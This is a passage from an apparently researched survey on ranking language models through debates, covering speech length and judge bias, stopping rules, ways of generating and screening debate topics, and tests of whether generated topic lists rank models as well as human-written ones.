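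A weak judge may gain more from extra speeches. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using debates judged by another model. Each debate had one speech, a speech and a reply, or a speech, a reply and a rebuttal. With a weakened judge, each extra speech helped the judge's verdicts stay reliable during training and made the trained model more accurate. With all three speeches, the model was almost as accurate as with the normal judge and two speeches. An organizer may therefore have to adjust the length to the judge as well as the topic.

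Some studies instead have models discuss a question in order to agree on an answer, which is less like a contest:

- *When Order Matters* (2026) tested three models on 50 difficult science questions. Accuracy and agreement rose at first and mostly leveled off by the fourth round.
- *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds with a pair of models, and got the highest accuracy, 79.7%, with just one. In longer discussions, Llama-3 sometimes got stuck in a loop and stopped making progress.

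The different results could come from the tasks, but the models, judges and rules differ too.

Two evaluations built for ranking models offer limited evidence on debate length. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer a question, criticize each other and ask follow-up questions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 91.67% with these exchanges and 86.67% when judges saw only the first answers. With nine models, that difference equals correcting three swaps between neighbors in the ranking. The comparison is also between a full debate and none, so it doesn't show whether a shorter debate would have done as well.

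In one example, two models correctly answered a mathematics question about an infinite series, and the judges called it a tie. After the debate, the judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo because it had explained the theory better. The extra speeches helped because both models already knew the answer. If one of them had got it wrong, the judges might not have needed any extra speeches to choose a winner.

None of these studies reports whether the best number of speeches or rounds differs from topic to topic. The theory gives good reasons to expect differences for some questions, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to affect a ranking.

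### Judges that prefer longer speeches

Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments, and debaters got higher ratings when they had higher word limits. Longer speeches may partly deserve this because they have room for better evidence, but the researchers thought the judges were also crediting length itself. They reduced the problem by limiting each speech to 150 words, for a total of 900 words between the two debaters over three rounds. A single adviser got 300 words per turn so that the judge had the same amount to read.

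This preference can look like an effect of the topic. Suppose the models find more to say for Side 1 of a topic and the judge likes long speeches. Side 1 will win more often even if its arguments are no better. In the earlier formula for a topic's advantage $\tau$, the log-odds that Side 1 wins become

$$\beta_i - \beta_j + \tau + \lambda \ln\!\left(\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2}\right),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the number of words on each side and $\lambda$ is the strength of the judge's preference. Self-play cancels the two skill terms but not the last one. With a made-up value of $\lambda = 2$, a side that wrote 300 words to its opponent's 200 would win 69% of debates between equal models, even on a perfectly balanced topic.

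This could explain some of the lopsided results from 2024. The debaters had no word limit, and the published tables don't include speech lengths. But the instructions listed conciseness as a judging criterion, which may have weakened the preference.

A strict length limit is a problem if some topics need more explanation than others. Zhao and colleagues allowed 300 words for most answers but 400 for writing, role-play, coding, and humanities and social science. They doubled the limit for turns that combined an answer with criticism and a new question, and cut off any text over the limit. They also told the judges to ignore length and to choose the shorter answer when two were equally good. Both models always had the same limits, so the extra room didn't favor either one.

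The same precaution makes sense for the number of turns. In *High Quality Real-Time Structured Debate Generation*, Bolton, Calderwood and colleagues (2020) compared debates written by people with debates from an early text generator. The generated debates ran for 5 to 15 exchanges, but the researchers showed raters only debates of length ten, so that nobody could prefer one for being longer or shorter.

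### When to stop a debate

If topics do need different lengths, a stopping rule could end each debate at the right length without anyone having to predict it. After at least two rounds, Cao and Zhao let the judge name a winner or ask for another round, up to a maximum of five. If there is no winner after five rounds, the side defending the official answer wins.

Their judge seems to have asked for extra rounds very rarely. They report "over 11,000" rounds in 5,500 debates, so if the true total is close to that, nearly every debate ended after the minimum of two. They don't report which questions led to longer debates, although that would be direct evidence of whether length depends on the topic.

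The choice of default winner can also affect the results. When Mistral 7B judged, it repeatedly failed to give its verdict in the required format, so the system defaulted to the official answer. Each of the four debaters finished with 149 to 151 wins, because each had defended the official answer equally often. Repeating a debate with the sides swapped turns this kind of default into a tie if both debates end by default.

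Longer debates may have helped judges in an earlier experiment with people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts two studies that used the same set of reading questions. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate didn't make judges more accurate, and Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that it did. Michael's team attributed the improvement partly to letting the judge decide when to end the debate. But their judges could also question the debaters and, unlike those in 2022, couldn't see any of the story, so it is hard to know how much the length contributed.

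Irving and his co-authors would continue a debate until one debater resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. They explicitly reject stopping when the judge feels sure. In the vacation example, the judge could have been sure about Bali after two speeches, having forgotten about the passport.

Language models may be bad at knowing when to resign, since a debater that becomes more confident as it argues will probably keep going. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on their own chances during 28 debates with an added round of rebuttals. Their average confidence rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% by the closing statements. Only one side can win, so the average should have stayed near 50%.

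Another rule would end the debate when neither side has a new argument. A program could easily detect repeated quotations or a model stuck in a loop, but it would have more trouble recognizing an old argument in new words. A losing debater could also prolong the debate by adding trivial points.

Or the judge could give a provisional verdict after each speech and end the debate once the verdict stops changing. In the vacation example, it would favor Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, so the debate would continue. But if the judge gave a verdict only after each of Bob's speeches, it would pick Bali twice in a row and end the debate before Alice could answer the point about expedited passports. Even with a verdict after every speech, a judge that strongly favored one side could end the debate before the argument that would have changed its verdict.

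Until someone tests these rules, a fixed debate length is safer for ranking models. It gives every pair of models the same opportunity to argue each topic, and evaluators know the cost in advance.

### An experiment that crosses topics with lengths

An evaluator could test the effect of topic on length with nine models and 25 topics, about half of which depend on a chain of sub-questions. Every pair of models would debate every topic twice, and each debate would have eight speeches of at most 150 words. The judge would give four verdicts on each debate, in separate sessions, after reading only the first two speeches, the first four, the first six and all eight. This would take 1,800 debates, 7,200 verdicts and 14,400 speeches, which is twice as many speeches as in the 2024 study.

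Using the same speeches for all four lengths prevents differences between separately generated debates from distorting the comparison. The debaters shouldn't know when the debate will end, because a model that expects to give the last speech may write a conclusion instead of a rebuttal. A smaller set of debates, each with a fixed total of, say, 600 words, would show whether extra speeches help because the models can answer each other or just because the judge has more to read.

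The main result would be each topic's separating power at each length. With 36 pairs per topic, chance could easily move this by 8 percentage points, so some topics would seem to have their own best length just by luck. To guard against this, the evaluator could find each topic's best length using half of the pairs, then check whether it separates more of the remaining pairs than a single length for all topics does. The evaluator could also check that the extra wins go to models that do better on the other topics, since a judge can become more decisive without becoming more accurate.

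If separate lengths didn't do better on the second half of the pairs, the evaluator could use the shortest length that works well across the whole list and run debates on more topics instead. If separate lengths did do better, the next step would be to repeat the test with a weaker judge, because the best length for a topic might change with the judge.

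## Ways of generating topics automatically

People wrote the 25 topics for the 2024 debates, but telling similar models apart takes many more. A public list also becomes less useful over time, because new models may train on it. A program can supply more topics by converting existing exam questions, by writing new questions, or by finding topics in news and online arguments.

### Lists that people write or sample

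The easiest way to avoid writing a list of topics is to take topics from an existing library. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew 710 topics from a library that other researchers had published the year before. They used 100 to produce training examples and 510 for practice debates, and kept the last 100 for testing, so the models they trained hadn't practiced on the test topics. Ten models then debated each test topic in every pairing and from both sides, for a total of 9,000 debates.

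A library of motions may still need filtering. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) started with 52 motions from a debate website, the opinion pages of the New York Times and earlier research. Two expert debaters rated how polarized each motion was, and the paper kept only 13 of the less polarized ones, including one on abolishing the US debt ceiling. These ratings don't measure side balance, since a motion that divides people sharply can still have two evenly matched sides.

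Student tournaments are another source. *DebateBench* (2025) uses 32 debates from competitions such as the World Universities Debating Championship, where most motions come with an "Info Slide" that explains key terms. A topic generator could write a similar note so that neither model loses by misunderstanding the motion.

Touché, a yearly series of research competitions on argumentation, automated more of the selection. In its 2025 debating task, each system had to argue against a simulated user. According to *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025), the organizers downloaded almost 2,000 threads from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A program kept 500 based on how well each thread matched a collection of about 300,000 arguments. The organizers then picked 100 by hand and cleaned up the text.

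The claims needed enough arguments in the collection because the competing systems had to use it. A language model that debates from its own knowledge doesn't need the collection, but the filter could still remove topics on which there is little to say. However, the filter favors subjects people have already argued about at length, which models are also likely to have seen in training.

### Converting exam questions into debates

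Cao and Zhao's method needs no new topics at all, because it reuses questions from existing benchmarks. Cao and Zhao drew 50 questions at random from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and turned each one into a debate:

1. They removed the wrong multiple-choice options and kept the question and its official answer.
2. One model received the official answer and had to defend it.
3. The other model was told, "The system has rejected the answer as incorrect." It had to propose a different answer and argue for that.
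4. GPT-4o judged which side had made the stronger case. It saw the question and the speeches but not the answer key, and its instructions said that it didn't need to work out the correct answer.

Removing the wrong options lets the second model choose an answer it can argue for. Cao and Zhao thought that keeping those options would force models to defend obviously wrong answers. They also wanted one side to start with the right answer, because the judge's biases can affect the result more when both answers are wrong.

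Each of the 11 models took part in 1,000 debates and defended the official answer in half of them.

| Model | Exam score on the 50 questions | Debates won out of 1,000 | Place by exam | Place by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 | 3 | 5 |
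| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 | 5 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38% | 395 | 10 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56% | 385 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 263 | 9 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 | 11 | 11 |

Only seven of the 55 pairs change order between the exam and the debates, a normalized Kendall tau distance of 0.13. Some of these changes may be noise, since GPT-4o led Mistral Large by a single question in the exam. Mixtral 8x7B moved the most, rising three places. It finished only ten wins above Mixtral 8x22B, which had answered nine more exam questions correctly.

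If debates rank the models in nearly the same order as the exam, they need another advantage to justify running 5,500 of them. Cao and Zhao mainly argue that debates resist contamination. To test this, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions. Its exam score rose from 50% to 82%, higher than that of any model in the table, but its debating didn't improve. It won 46% of its debates against the original Llama, and its win rate against DeepSeek V3 went from 17% to 16%.

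Cao and Zhao conclude that the trained model debated worse, but with 100 debates against each opponent, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, a gain of 32 percentage points on the exam brought no visible gain in debate.

The rules make this result less surprising. One debater receives the official answer and the other sees it before choosing an alternative, so memorizing the answer gives a model no information that its opponent lacks. Memorized explanations might still help, and one test with a small model can't rule that out.

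The results for each role are less reassuring. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer. Cao and Zhao take this as evidence that debates reveal true competence, but it also means that GPT-4o chose DeepSeek V3's alternative over the official answer nine times out of ten. Some alternatives may have been right, because answer keys contain mistakes and a question may have several good answers once the multiple-choice options are removed. However, this seems unlikely to explain most of the 90%.

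DeepSeek V3's debates with Llama 3.1 8B give a rough idea of how much the official answer is worth. DeepSeek V3 won 88% of them when defending that answer and 78% when attacking it. With $d$ for its advantage in skill and $s$ for the advantage of having the official answer, the earlier formula gives

$$\sigma(d+s) = 0.88, \qquad \sigma(d-s) = 0.78,$$

so $d \approx 1.63$ and $s \approx 0.36$. On the Elo scale, the difference in skill is about 280 points and the official answer is worth about 60. A topic that split 15 to 1 in the 2024 self-play debates gave its favored side about 470. Converted questions therefore seem fairly balanced on average, though single questions may not be.

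Topics made from exam questions are balanced because the judge often can't tell which answer is right. That's acceptable for measuring persuasion. For measuring knowledge, giving the models the exam itself is more direct and costs less to run, provided they haven't trained on it.

Cao and Zhao repeated the debates among four of the models with seven judges. Every judge that could follow the format ranked the four in the same order, but the gaps between the models' win counts varied by judge. With GPT-4o mini judging, the best debater won 233 of its 300 debates and the worst won 61. With Llama 3.1 8B judging, they won 167 and 127. An evaluator with a weak judge would need more questions to establish the same order.

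To check the method on other questions, Cao and Zhao ran debates among five open models on all 448 questions in the main GPQA set. The results contained no cycles. However, the judge, Llama 4 Scout, was also a contestant and won between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent, so a second judge would have been useful.

They also suggest a way to add a model to an existing ranking with fewer debates. The new model first debates one near the middle, then one higher or lower depending on the result, and so on until its place is determined. With 11 models already ranked, this takes at most four opponents and 400 debates on the 50 questions, compared with 1,100 debates against all 11. The method works only if the existing order is reliable, and one unlucky result against a closely matched model could put the new model in the wrong part of the ranking.

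### A model that writes the questions

Converted questions are no newer than the exam they come from. In Auto-Arena, by Zhao and colleagues, a language model called the examiner writes new questions. It receives a domain, an example and the number of questions required, along with instructions to write varied, difficult questions that users might really ask and that a chatbot can answer without further information.

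The questions cover eight domains:

- writing, such as a marketing strategy for a sustainable fashion company
- role-play, such as a 19th-century British detective investigating a disappearance
- extracting information from a passage that the examiner also writes
- reasoning puzzles
- mathematics
- programming
- science and technology
- the humanities and social sciences, such as the effects of China's one-child policy

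Each pair of models gets 40 questions, five from each domain. In the main experiment, nine models each met four opponents of similar rank.

Auto-Arena also replaces the single judge with a committee of the five highest-ranked models, excluding the two contestants and any model from the same family as either. Each member gives a verdict with reasons, reads the other verdicts and may revise its own, and then the majority decides. The discussion raised agreement between pairs of judges from 53% to 64%. Human judges agreed 67% of the time on MT-Bench, an earlier set of open-ended questions.

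#### Agreement with human rankings

Zhao and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena's using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $D_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%. After they added six models to the original nine, the correlation was 92.14%. That could mean, for example, that ten models are two places off, four are one place off and one is in the same place.

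That was the best result of any method tested, but such figures can depend heavily on which models are included. The figure for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 1,000 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users, fell from 85.71% to 45.36% when the comparison grew to 15 models.

The high correlation also doesn't show that a model writes questions as well as people do, since the debates and the committee contributed to the correlation too. The closest comparison is between the version without debates, which has a correlation of 86.67%, and MT-Bench, which uses questions written by people and has a correlation of 82.86%. But MT-Bench uses a single judge, and the two figures probably cover different sets of models, because no ranking of nine models without ties can give exactly 82.86%.

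Generating questions in another language took little extra work. Zhao and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and ran a tournament with 11 models. Seven of them were also on Chatbot Arena's Chinese leaderboard, and the correlation between the two rankings was 92.86%. With seven models, that is equivalent to two pairs of neighboring models trading places.

#### What the questions cost and how well they held up

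Writing the questions takes few tokens compared with debating and judging them. In the published version of their study, Zhao and colleagues report that the examiner reads an average of 25 tokens and writes 38 for each question. The two debaters together read more than 15,000 tokens and write about 2,700, and the five judges read about 26,000 before they start their discussion. The examiner therefore accounts for less than 0.2% of all tokens.

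Zhao and colleagues also checked the mathematics, reasoning and programming questions by hand and found that all of them could be solved. They then searched the web for 100 of the generated questions and for 100 from each of three older benchmarks. They found exact matches for 2% of the generated questions, compared with 18% to 42% for the benchmarks. When they used a looser test for similar wording, they found matches for 28% of the generated questions, compared with 35% to 43% for the benchmarks.

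Two volunteers tried to tell generated mathematics questions from real ones, with the option of saying that they couldn't tell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people mostly can't. The first volunteer's results fit this conclusion, with as many right answers as wrong ones. But the second was right on about 39% of the questions (23) and wrong on only 12% (7). Guessing would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 200 tries, so this volunteer probably did notice a difference.

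The other two checks compared win rates between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku:

| Source of the mathematics questions | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate |
|---|---|
| Generated questions | 80% |
| Exams and human-written benchmarks | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo as examiner | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku as examiner | 77% |

The first two rows suggest that generated questions give similar results to real ones. The last two show that a model's own questions didn't give it enough of an advantage to change the winner. But each set had only about 30 questions, which is too few to rule out a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points. The two models also differed so much in strength that almost any questions would have ranked them correctly, so two models of similar strength would have made a better test.

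#### Why these questions aren't debate topics

Auto-Arena's questions don't have opposing sides, so both models can give the same correct answer when asked, for example, to solve a differential equation. There are no sides to balance, but speaking order still matters, so Zhao and colleagues chose at random which model went first. The models also partly determine the topic by asking each other follow-up questions, so two pairs that start from the same question may end up discussing different things.

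Small changes to the prompt might produce two-sided topics. Researchers could prompt the model for questions on which informed people disagree, with a sentence for each side, instead of questions that users might ask. The one-child policy question calls for an analysis, but it could become a debate about whether the policy did more harm than good. Zhao and colleagues say that adapting Auto-Arena to a new domain requires changing only the description of that domain, but they haven't tested this for motions with assigned sides.

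### Topics from news, arguments and other topics

Models already write most parts of a debate other than the topic. In *GRASP* (2026), a model receives a motion, a side and an angle, and writes short arguments. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), GPT-4o expands 762 opinions from the debating website Kialo into 3,810 longer arguments, using Reddit comments as a guide to style. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a model writes whole debates one speech at a time. In all three papers, the model starts from a topic it didn't write.

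One way to fill this gap is to infer topics from existing arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) includes this among its 46 tasks, which are drawn from 33 collections of arguments. A program could do this every week with a newspaper's opinion pages. For instance, it would turn an editorial against a new bridge toll into a debate about whether the toll should go ahead. Models trained before the news broke couldn't have seen that dispute, although they would know the usual arguments about tolls.

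#### Writing the missing side

An editorial usually argues for one side only, so the program has to write the other. Touché's organizers faced a similar problem because they wanted one claim that each argument supports and one that it attacks, but their source provided only one of the two. When the attacked claim was missing, they used Llama 3.1 to write the opposite of the supported claim. In an example from Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (2025), the argument that pineapple on pizza insults the dish's Italian origins supports "Pineapple does not belong on pizza" and attacks "Pineapple belongs on pizza."

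Both sides' positions should be written down before the debate starts, because otherwise both debaters can end up arguing the same side. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) describes a debate on the topic "The Earth is not flat" in which the simulated user argued that the Earth is round. GPT-4.1 was supposed to challenge the user, but it agreed and added more evidence. The official annotators failed its reply on all four criteria, while six language models acting as judges passed it on all four. A model judge may therefore fail to notice that both debaters are on the same side.

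Adding "not" to one side's position to create the other's can also make a debate uneven. If Side 1 has to show that remote work is good for companies and Side 2 only has to show that it isn't, Side 2 can win by arguing that it makes no difference. Assigning each side one of two specific policies that can't both be adopted gives both sides something to defend.

#### Expanding existing topics

Before large language models, researchers at IBM worked on finding new debate topics related to existing ones. Bar-Haim, Krieger and colleagues (2019) called this "debate topic expansion" in *From Surrogacy to Adoption; From Bitcoin to Cryptocurrency*. Their program starts with a topic and looks for related concepts among the subjects of Wikipedia articles.

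Bar-Haim and colleagues distinguish consistent expansions from contrastive ones, and their paper's title seems to give an example of each. Cryptocurrency is a more general version of bitcoin, so an argument against cryptocurrency usually counts against bitcoin too. Adoption is an alternative to surrogacy, so an argument for adoption may count against surrogacy. A program that confuses the two kinds will assign arguments to the wrong side.

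IBM Research's *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021) presents topic expansion as one part of Project Debater, a system that debated people using claims and evidence from about 400 million articles. Topic expansion was meant to widen the discussion of a topic, but an evaluator could use the same idea to generate new topics for ranking models. These would overlap with the originals and need checking. For example, replacing "surrogacy" with "adoption" in a motion to ban surrogacy would produce a motion that hardly anyone supports.

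### A worked pipeline

Suppose an organizer wants 100 two-sided topics for an evaluation of nine models. The pipeline below combines the methods above with self-play. Its thresholds are suggestions, and the three topics and their results are invented.

1. **Generate candidates.** Two or three models that aren't contestants write 400 questions across ten subject areas. The prompt gives an example and asks for questions on which informed people disagree.
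2. **Remove duplicates.** A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. When two questions have a cosine similarity above 0.8, the threshold that Zhao and colleagues used in their web search, only one stays.
3. **Write both sides.** A model writes one sentence for each side and a short note explaining unfamiliar terms. A second model checks that the two positions can't both be adopted.
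4. **Run self-play debates.** Four models, two weak and two strong, each debate the topic against themselves twice, once with Side 1 opening and once with Side 2. If one side wins all eight debates, the topic goes. Otherwise, four more models do the same.
5. **Keep the balanced topics.** A topic stays if each side has won at least 3 of the 16 debates and the winning side doesn't simply depend on how strong the model is.
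6. **Freeze the list.** The organizer fixes the topics before any two contestants meet.

The first candidate is "Should cities close their centers to private cars?" Another generator produces "Should downtowns be car-free?", which the program removes as a duplicate. In self-play, Side 1 wins five of the first eight debates and four of the next eight, for a total of 9 to 7. The topic stays after 16 debates.

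The second is "Should public libraries charge people to borrow books?" The sides are easy to write, but the side against charging wins all eight debates, so the topic is dropped after those eight. If the topic were perfectly balanced and the debates independent, there would be a 1 in 128 chance of one side winning all eight. If each model's two debates always had the same winner, the chance would be 1 in 8. The test may therefore discard some good topics, which is tolerable because replacements take almost no effort to write.

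The third topic begins as "Is remote work good for companies?" To make the sides more specific, the model rewrites them for a five-day week. Side 1 says companies should let office staff work from home at least three days a week, and Side 2 says companies should require them to be in the office at least three days a week. Each side wins eight debates, but Side 1 wins all the debates between weak models and Side 2 wins all those between strong ones.

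The 2024 topic on whether AI is good for society showed the same pattern and still separated half of the model pairs. But a topic like this is lopsided whenever two models of similar strength debate it, so the organizer either drops it after 16 debates or rewords it and tests it again.

#### Counting the debates

These three candidates took 40 debates to produce one topic. For the full list, assume that generated topics are about as lopsided as the 25 from 2024. Eight of those were shut-outs, with one side winning all 16 self-play debates. Another six were nearly as lopsided, and the AI topic depended on the model, which leaves ten. At that rate, the organizer needs 250 candidates for 100 topics:

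- First eight debates for all 250 candidates: 2,000
- Eight more for the 170 that aren't shut-outs: 1,360
- Total for screening: 3,360
- The evaluation itself, with nine models and 100 topics: 7,200

The total is 10,560 debates, which would also be enough for about 147 topics without screening. In 2024, an average topic separated 39% of the pairs that didn't involve GPT-4, so 147 unscreened topics would give about 57 decided topics per pair. The 100 screened topics would have to separate 57% of pairs to match that. The 17 topics from 2024 that weren't shut-outs separated 50%. Stricter screening might raise that figure, but the two options are close.

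A lighter version looks better for a single evaluation. The organizer runs only the first eight debates on each candidate and removes only the shut-outs. Finding 100 topics then takes about 147 candidates and 1,176 screening debates, which brings the total to 8,376 debates. The same total would cover 116 topics without screening, but only about 45 of those would be decided per pair, compared with about 50 of the 100 screened topics.

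The full screening makes more sense for a list the organizer will use several times or with more models. With 20 models, the evaluation takes 38,000 debates, and the full screening adds less than a tenth to that. These estimates depend on generated topics being as lopsided as the 2024 ones. A pilot with 25 candidates and 200 debates would give the organizer a rough idea of whether they are.

#### Freezing the list

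Freezing covers the wording of both sides, the explanatory notes, the length of the debates and the choice of judge. If the organizer could still change topics after seeing the results, they could easily remove the ones on which a favored model did badly, even without meaning to.

The list should also stay private until the evaluation is over. Unused topics that pass screening can go into the next edition, by which time models may have trained on the first edition's topics.

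A topic that is balanced under one judge can be lopsided under another, so the balance needs another check when the judge changes. The organizer can save the self-play debates and have the new judge read them. For 100 topics with 16 debates each, that takes 1,600 verdicts but no new speeches.

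## How to tell whether generated topics are good enough

Self-play can show that a topic's two sides are reasonably even, but a list of 100 even topics can still rank models badly. All 100 might be about schools, or they might happen to suit one contestant. A generated list is good enough if it ranks models in the order a good human list would, does so at least as precisely, and keeps doing so as models improve. An organizer can check this with six tests:

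| Test | How to run it | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | Rank the same models with a generated list and a human list of equal length | The rankings differ no more than those from two human lists |
| Precision | Split the generated list in half and rank the models with each half | The halves agree at least as well as two halves of the human list |
| Separating power | Count the model pairs that each topic decides | The average is at least as high as for the human list |
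| Side balance | Hold self-play debates in both speaking orders | No more lopsided topics than in the human list |
| Coverage | Have people sort the topics by subject | The proportions match a plan written in advance |
| Clarity | Ask two people to write down separately what each side must defend | They agree on nearly every topic |

Separating power can be misleading on its own. When two equally skilled models debate a perfectly balanced topic, one still wins from both sides half the time by luck. A topic list that measured nothing could therefore separate 50% of pairs, more than the 39% for the 2024 topics without GPT-4. The precision test would detect such a list, because lucky wins in one half don't recur in the other.

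### Why the comparison needs two human lists

A generated list and a human list will rank some models differently even if both lists are excellent. In the 2024 debates, GPT-3.5 beat Llama-2-70b by two topics to one, with 22 tied. If we split those 25 topics at random into groups of 12 and 13, different models win the two groups about a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one group is tied. GPT-3.5 never wins both groups, so a generated list that put Llama-2-70b ahead would be no evidence against the generator.

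The same reasoning applies to a whole ranking. Suppose an organizer has 50 human topics, 25 generated ones and nine models, which takes 5,400 debates. Over many random draws of 25 human topics, the human and generated rankings reverse an average of 5 of the 36 pairs. That sounds like a fault in the generated list. But if two halves of the human list also reverse 5 pairs on average, the generated list does as well as a second human list would. If the human halves reverse only one pair, the other four reversals need explaining. (These numbers are invented.)

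The lists must have equal lengths because shorter lists produce noisier rankings. Comparing the 25 generated topics with all 50 human ones, and then comparing human halves of 25, would flatter the generator. When the lengths can't be equal, a standard correction from psychological testing helps. If the models' scores on two halves of a list have a correlation of $r$, the estimated reliability of the full list is $R = 2r/(1+r)$, and the highest correlation to expect between a human list and a generated one is

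$$\sqrt{R_{\text{human}} \times R_{\text{generated}}}.$$

If the half-list correlations are 0.75 for the human list and 0.80 for the generated one, the ceiling on the correlation between the two lists is about 0.87, so an observed correlation of 0.85 is close to the highest you could expect. If both half-list correlations are 0.95, the ceiling is 0.97, and 0.85 is well below it.

Two tests often disagree even when people write both. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they aim to measure similar skills.

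Good agreement between halves of the generated list isn't enough either. If all 25 topics were about school clothing, the halves would agree well, but we would learn little about how the models argue about energy or medicine. The human list also has to be good enough to use as a standard. A third of the 2024 topics were shut-outs in self-play, so a generator that reproduced that list's faults would pass some of these tests too easily.

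### Near-duplicates and narrow lists

Most of the evidence on faults in generated tests comes from exam questions, translation, chat prompts and creative writing rather than two-sided motions, but it gives good reason to expect generated topics to repeat. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended queries to more than 70 models and found that individual models repeated themselves and different models often gave strikingly similar answers.

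The size of the effect is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agree that answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for 50 metaphors about time each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But they object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

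This matters for removing duplicates, because all the topics from a generator answer much the same prompt. Deleting one topic from every pair with a similarity above 0.8 might remove many distinct disputes. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model. A safer method is to have people label a few hundred pairs of topics as the same dispute or different ones, then choose the threshold that best separates the two groups.

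Undetected duplicate topics make an evaluation's results look more precise than they are. Suppose 100 topics are 20 disputes in five wordings each, and results on different wordings of the same dispute have a correlation of 0.5. By the design effect formula, the 100 topics are equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

A list can also be narrow without containing duplicates. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared school mathematics problems written by six models with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum. About 49% of the curriculum's problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Less than 1% of the models' problems asked students to analyze someone's reasoning, and less than 1% asked them to connect two representations.

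Asking for variety made the problems more varied, but mostly in surface details. By embedding similarity, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems were then no more alike than the human ones (0.342 and 0.347). Across the models, however, 64% of problems were still computations. When the researchers masked names and numbers, the strongest models lost between a quarter and half of their gain on a measure of shared wording.

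A topic generator could fail in the same way by writing "Should schools ban phones?", "Should offices ban perfume?" and "Should parks ban drones?" The subjects differ, but each debate is about whether a nuisance justifies a ban. Lists written by people have this problem too, as the many "Should" questions on the 2024 list show. The coverage plan should therefore set quotas for the kind of dispute as well as the subject, including comparisons, predictions and questions of definition.

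Using several models to generate topics should also help. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that model-written stories resembled each other more than human-written ones did, especially when they came from the same model. In *LiteLong* (2025), two models independently propose topics for each category of a book-trade subject classification, and a third, usually slightly weaker, removes overlapping or low-quality ones. *LiteLong* used the topics to produce training documents, but the method would work for debates with little change.

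### Topics that favor their own generator

A model that writes the topics might choose subjects it knows well or phrase questions in a way that suits it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation, translate all the texts and judge the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average across four translation directions. The researchers repeated the test with chat prompts, which are closer to debate topics. The table gives the difference between a model's average rank on its own test and on the other two models' tests. Ranks run from 1 to 3, so a negative number means the model ranked better on its own test.

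| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is near zero in languages the models know well. The results for Gemini and Claude fit that conclusion, but GPT-4.1's measured bias is about the same in English as in Bemba, a Zambian language. The bias is less of a concern for organizers with English topics, but they can't assume it is absent.

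In the translation tests, Claude's average bias was −0.093 when it only wrote the texts and a separate program scored the translations, but −0.550 when it also judged the translations. The generator should therefore not be the judge. Using the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, instead of the 50 most alike, reduced GPT-4.1's bias from −0.296 to −0.195 and eliminated Claude's.

In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and on average they did better on their own tests than on human benchmarks. Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys (67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding), because a model tends to repeat the mistake it made when writing the key. The choice of subject contributed 18% and 11%, and style contributed the rest. Contested motions have no answer key, so they avoid the largest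 source of the advantage. A generator that writes factual topics along with their answers would reintroduce it.

Combining questions from several generators reduced bias the most. In mathematics, the average bias was still 0.100 after the researchers varied the subjects and style and corrected the answer keys. Pooling the generators' questions cut it to 0.022 and raised the correlation with a human benchmark from 0.84 to 0.92. With simple pooling, going from three generators to seven reduced the bias from 0.031 to 0.008.

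Zhao and colleagues took two simpler precautions in Auto-Arena. They didn't tell the examiner that it would also compete, and they didn't limit it to questions it could answer confidently.

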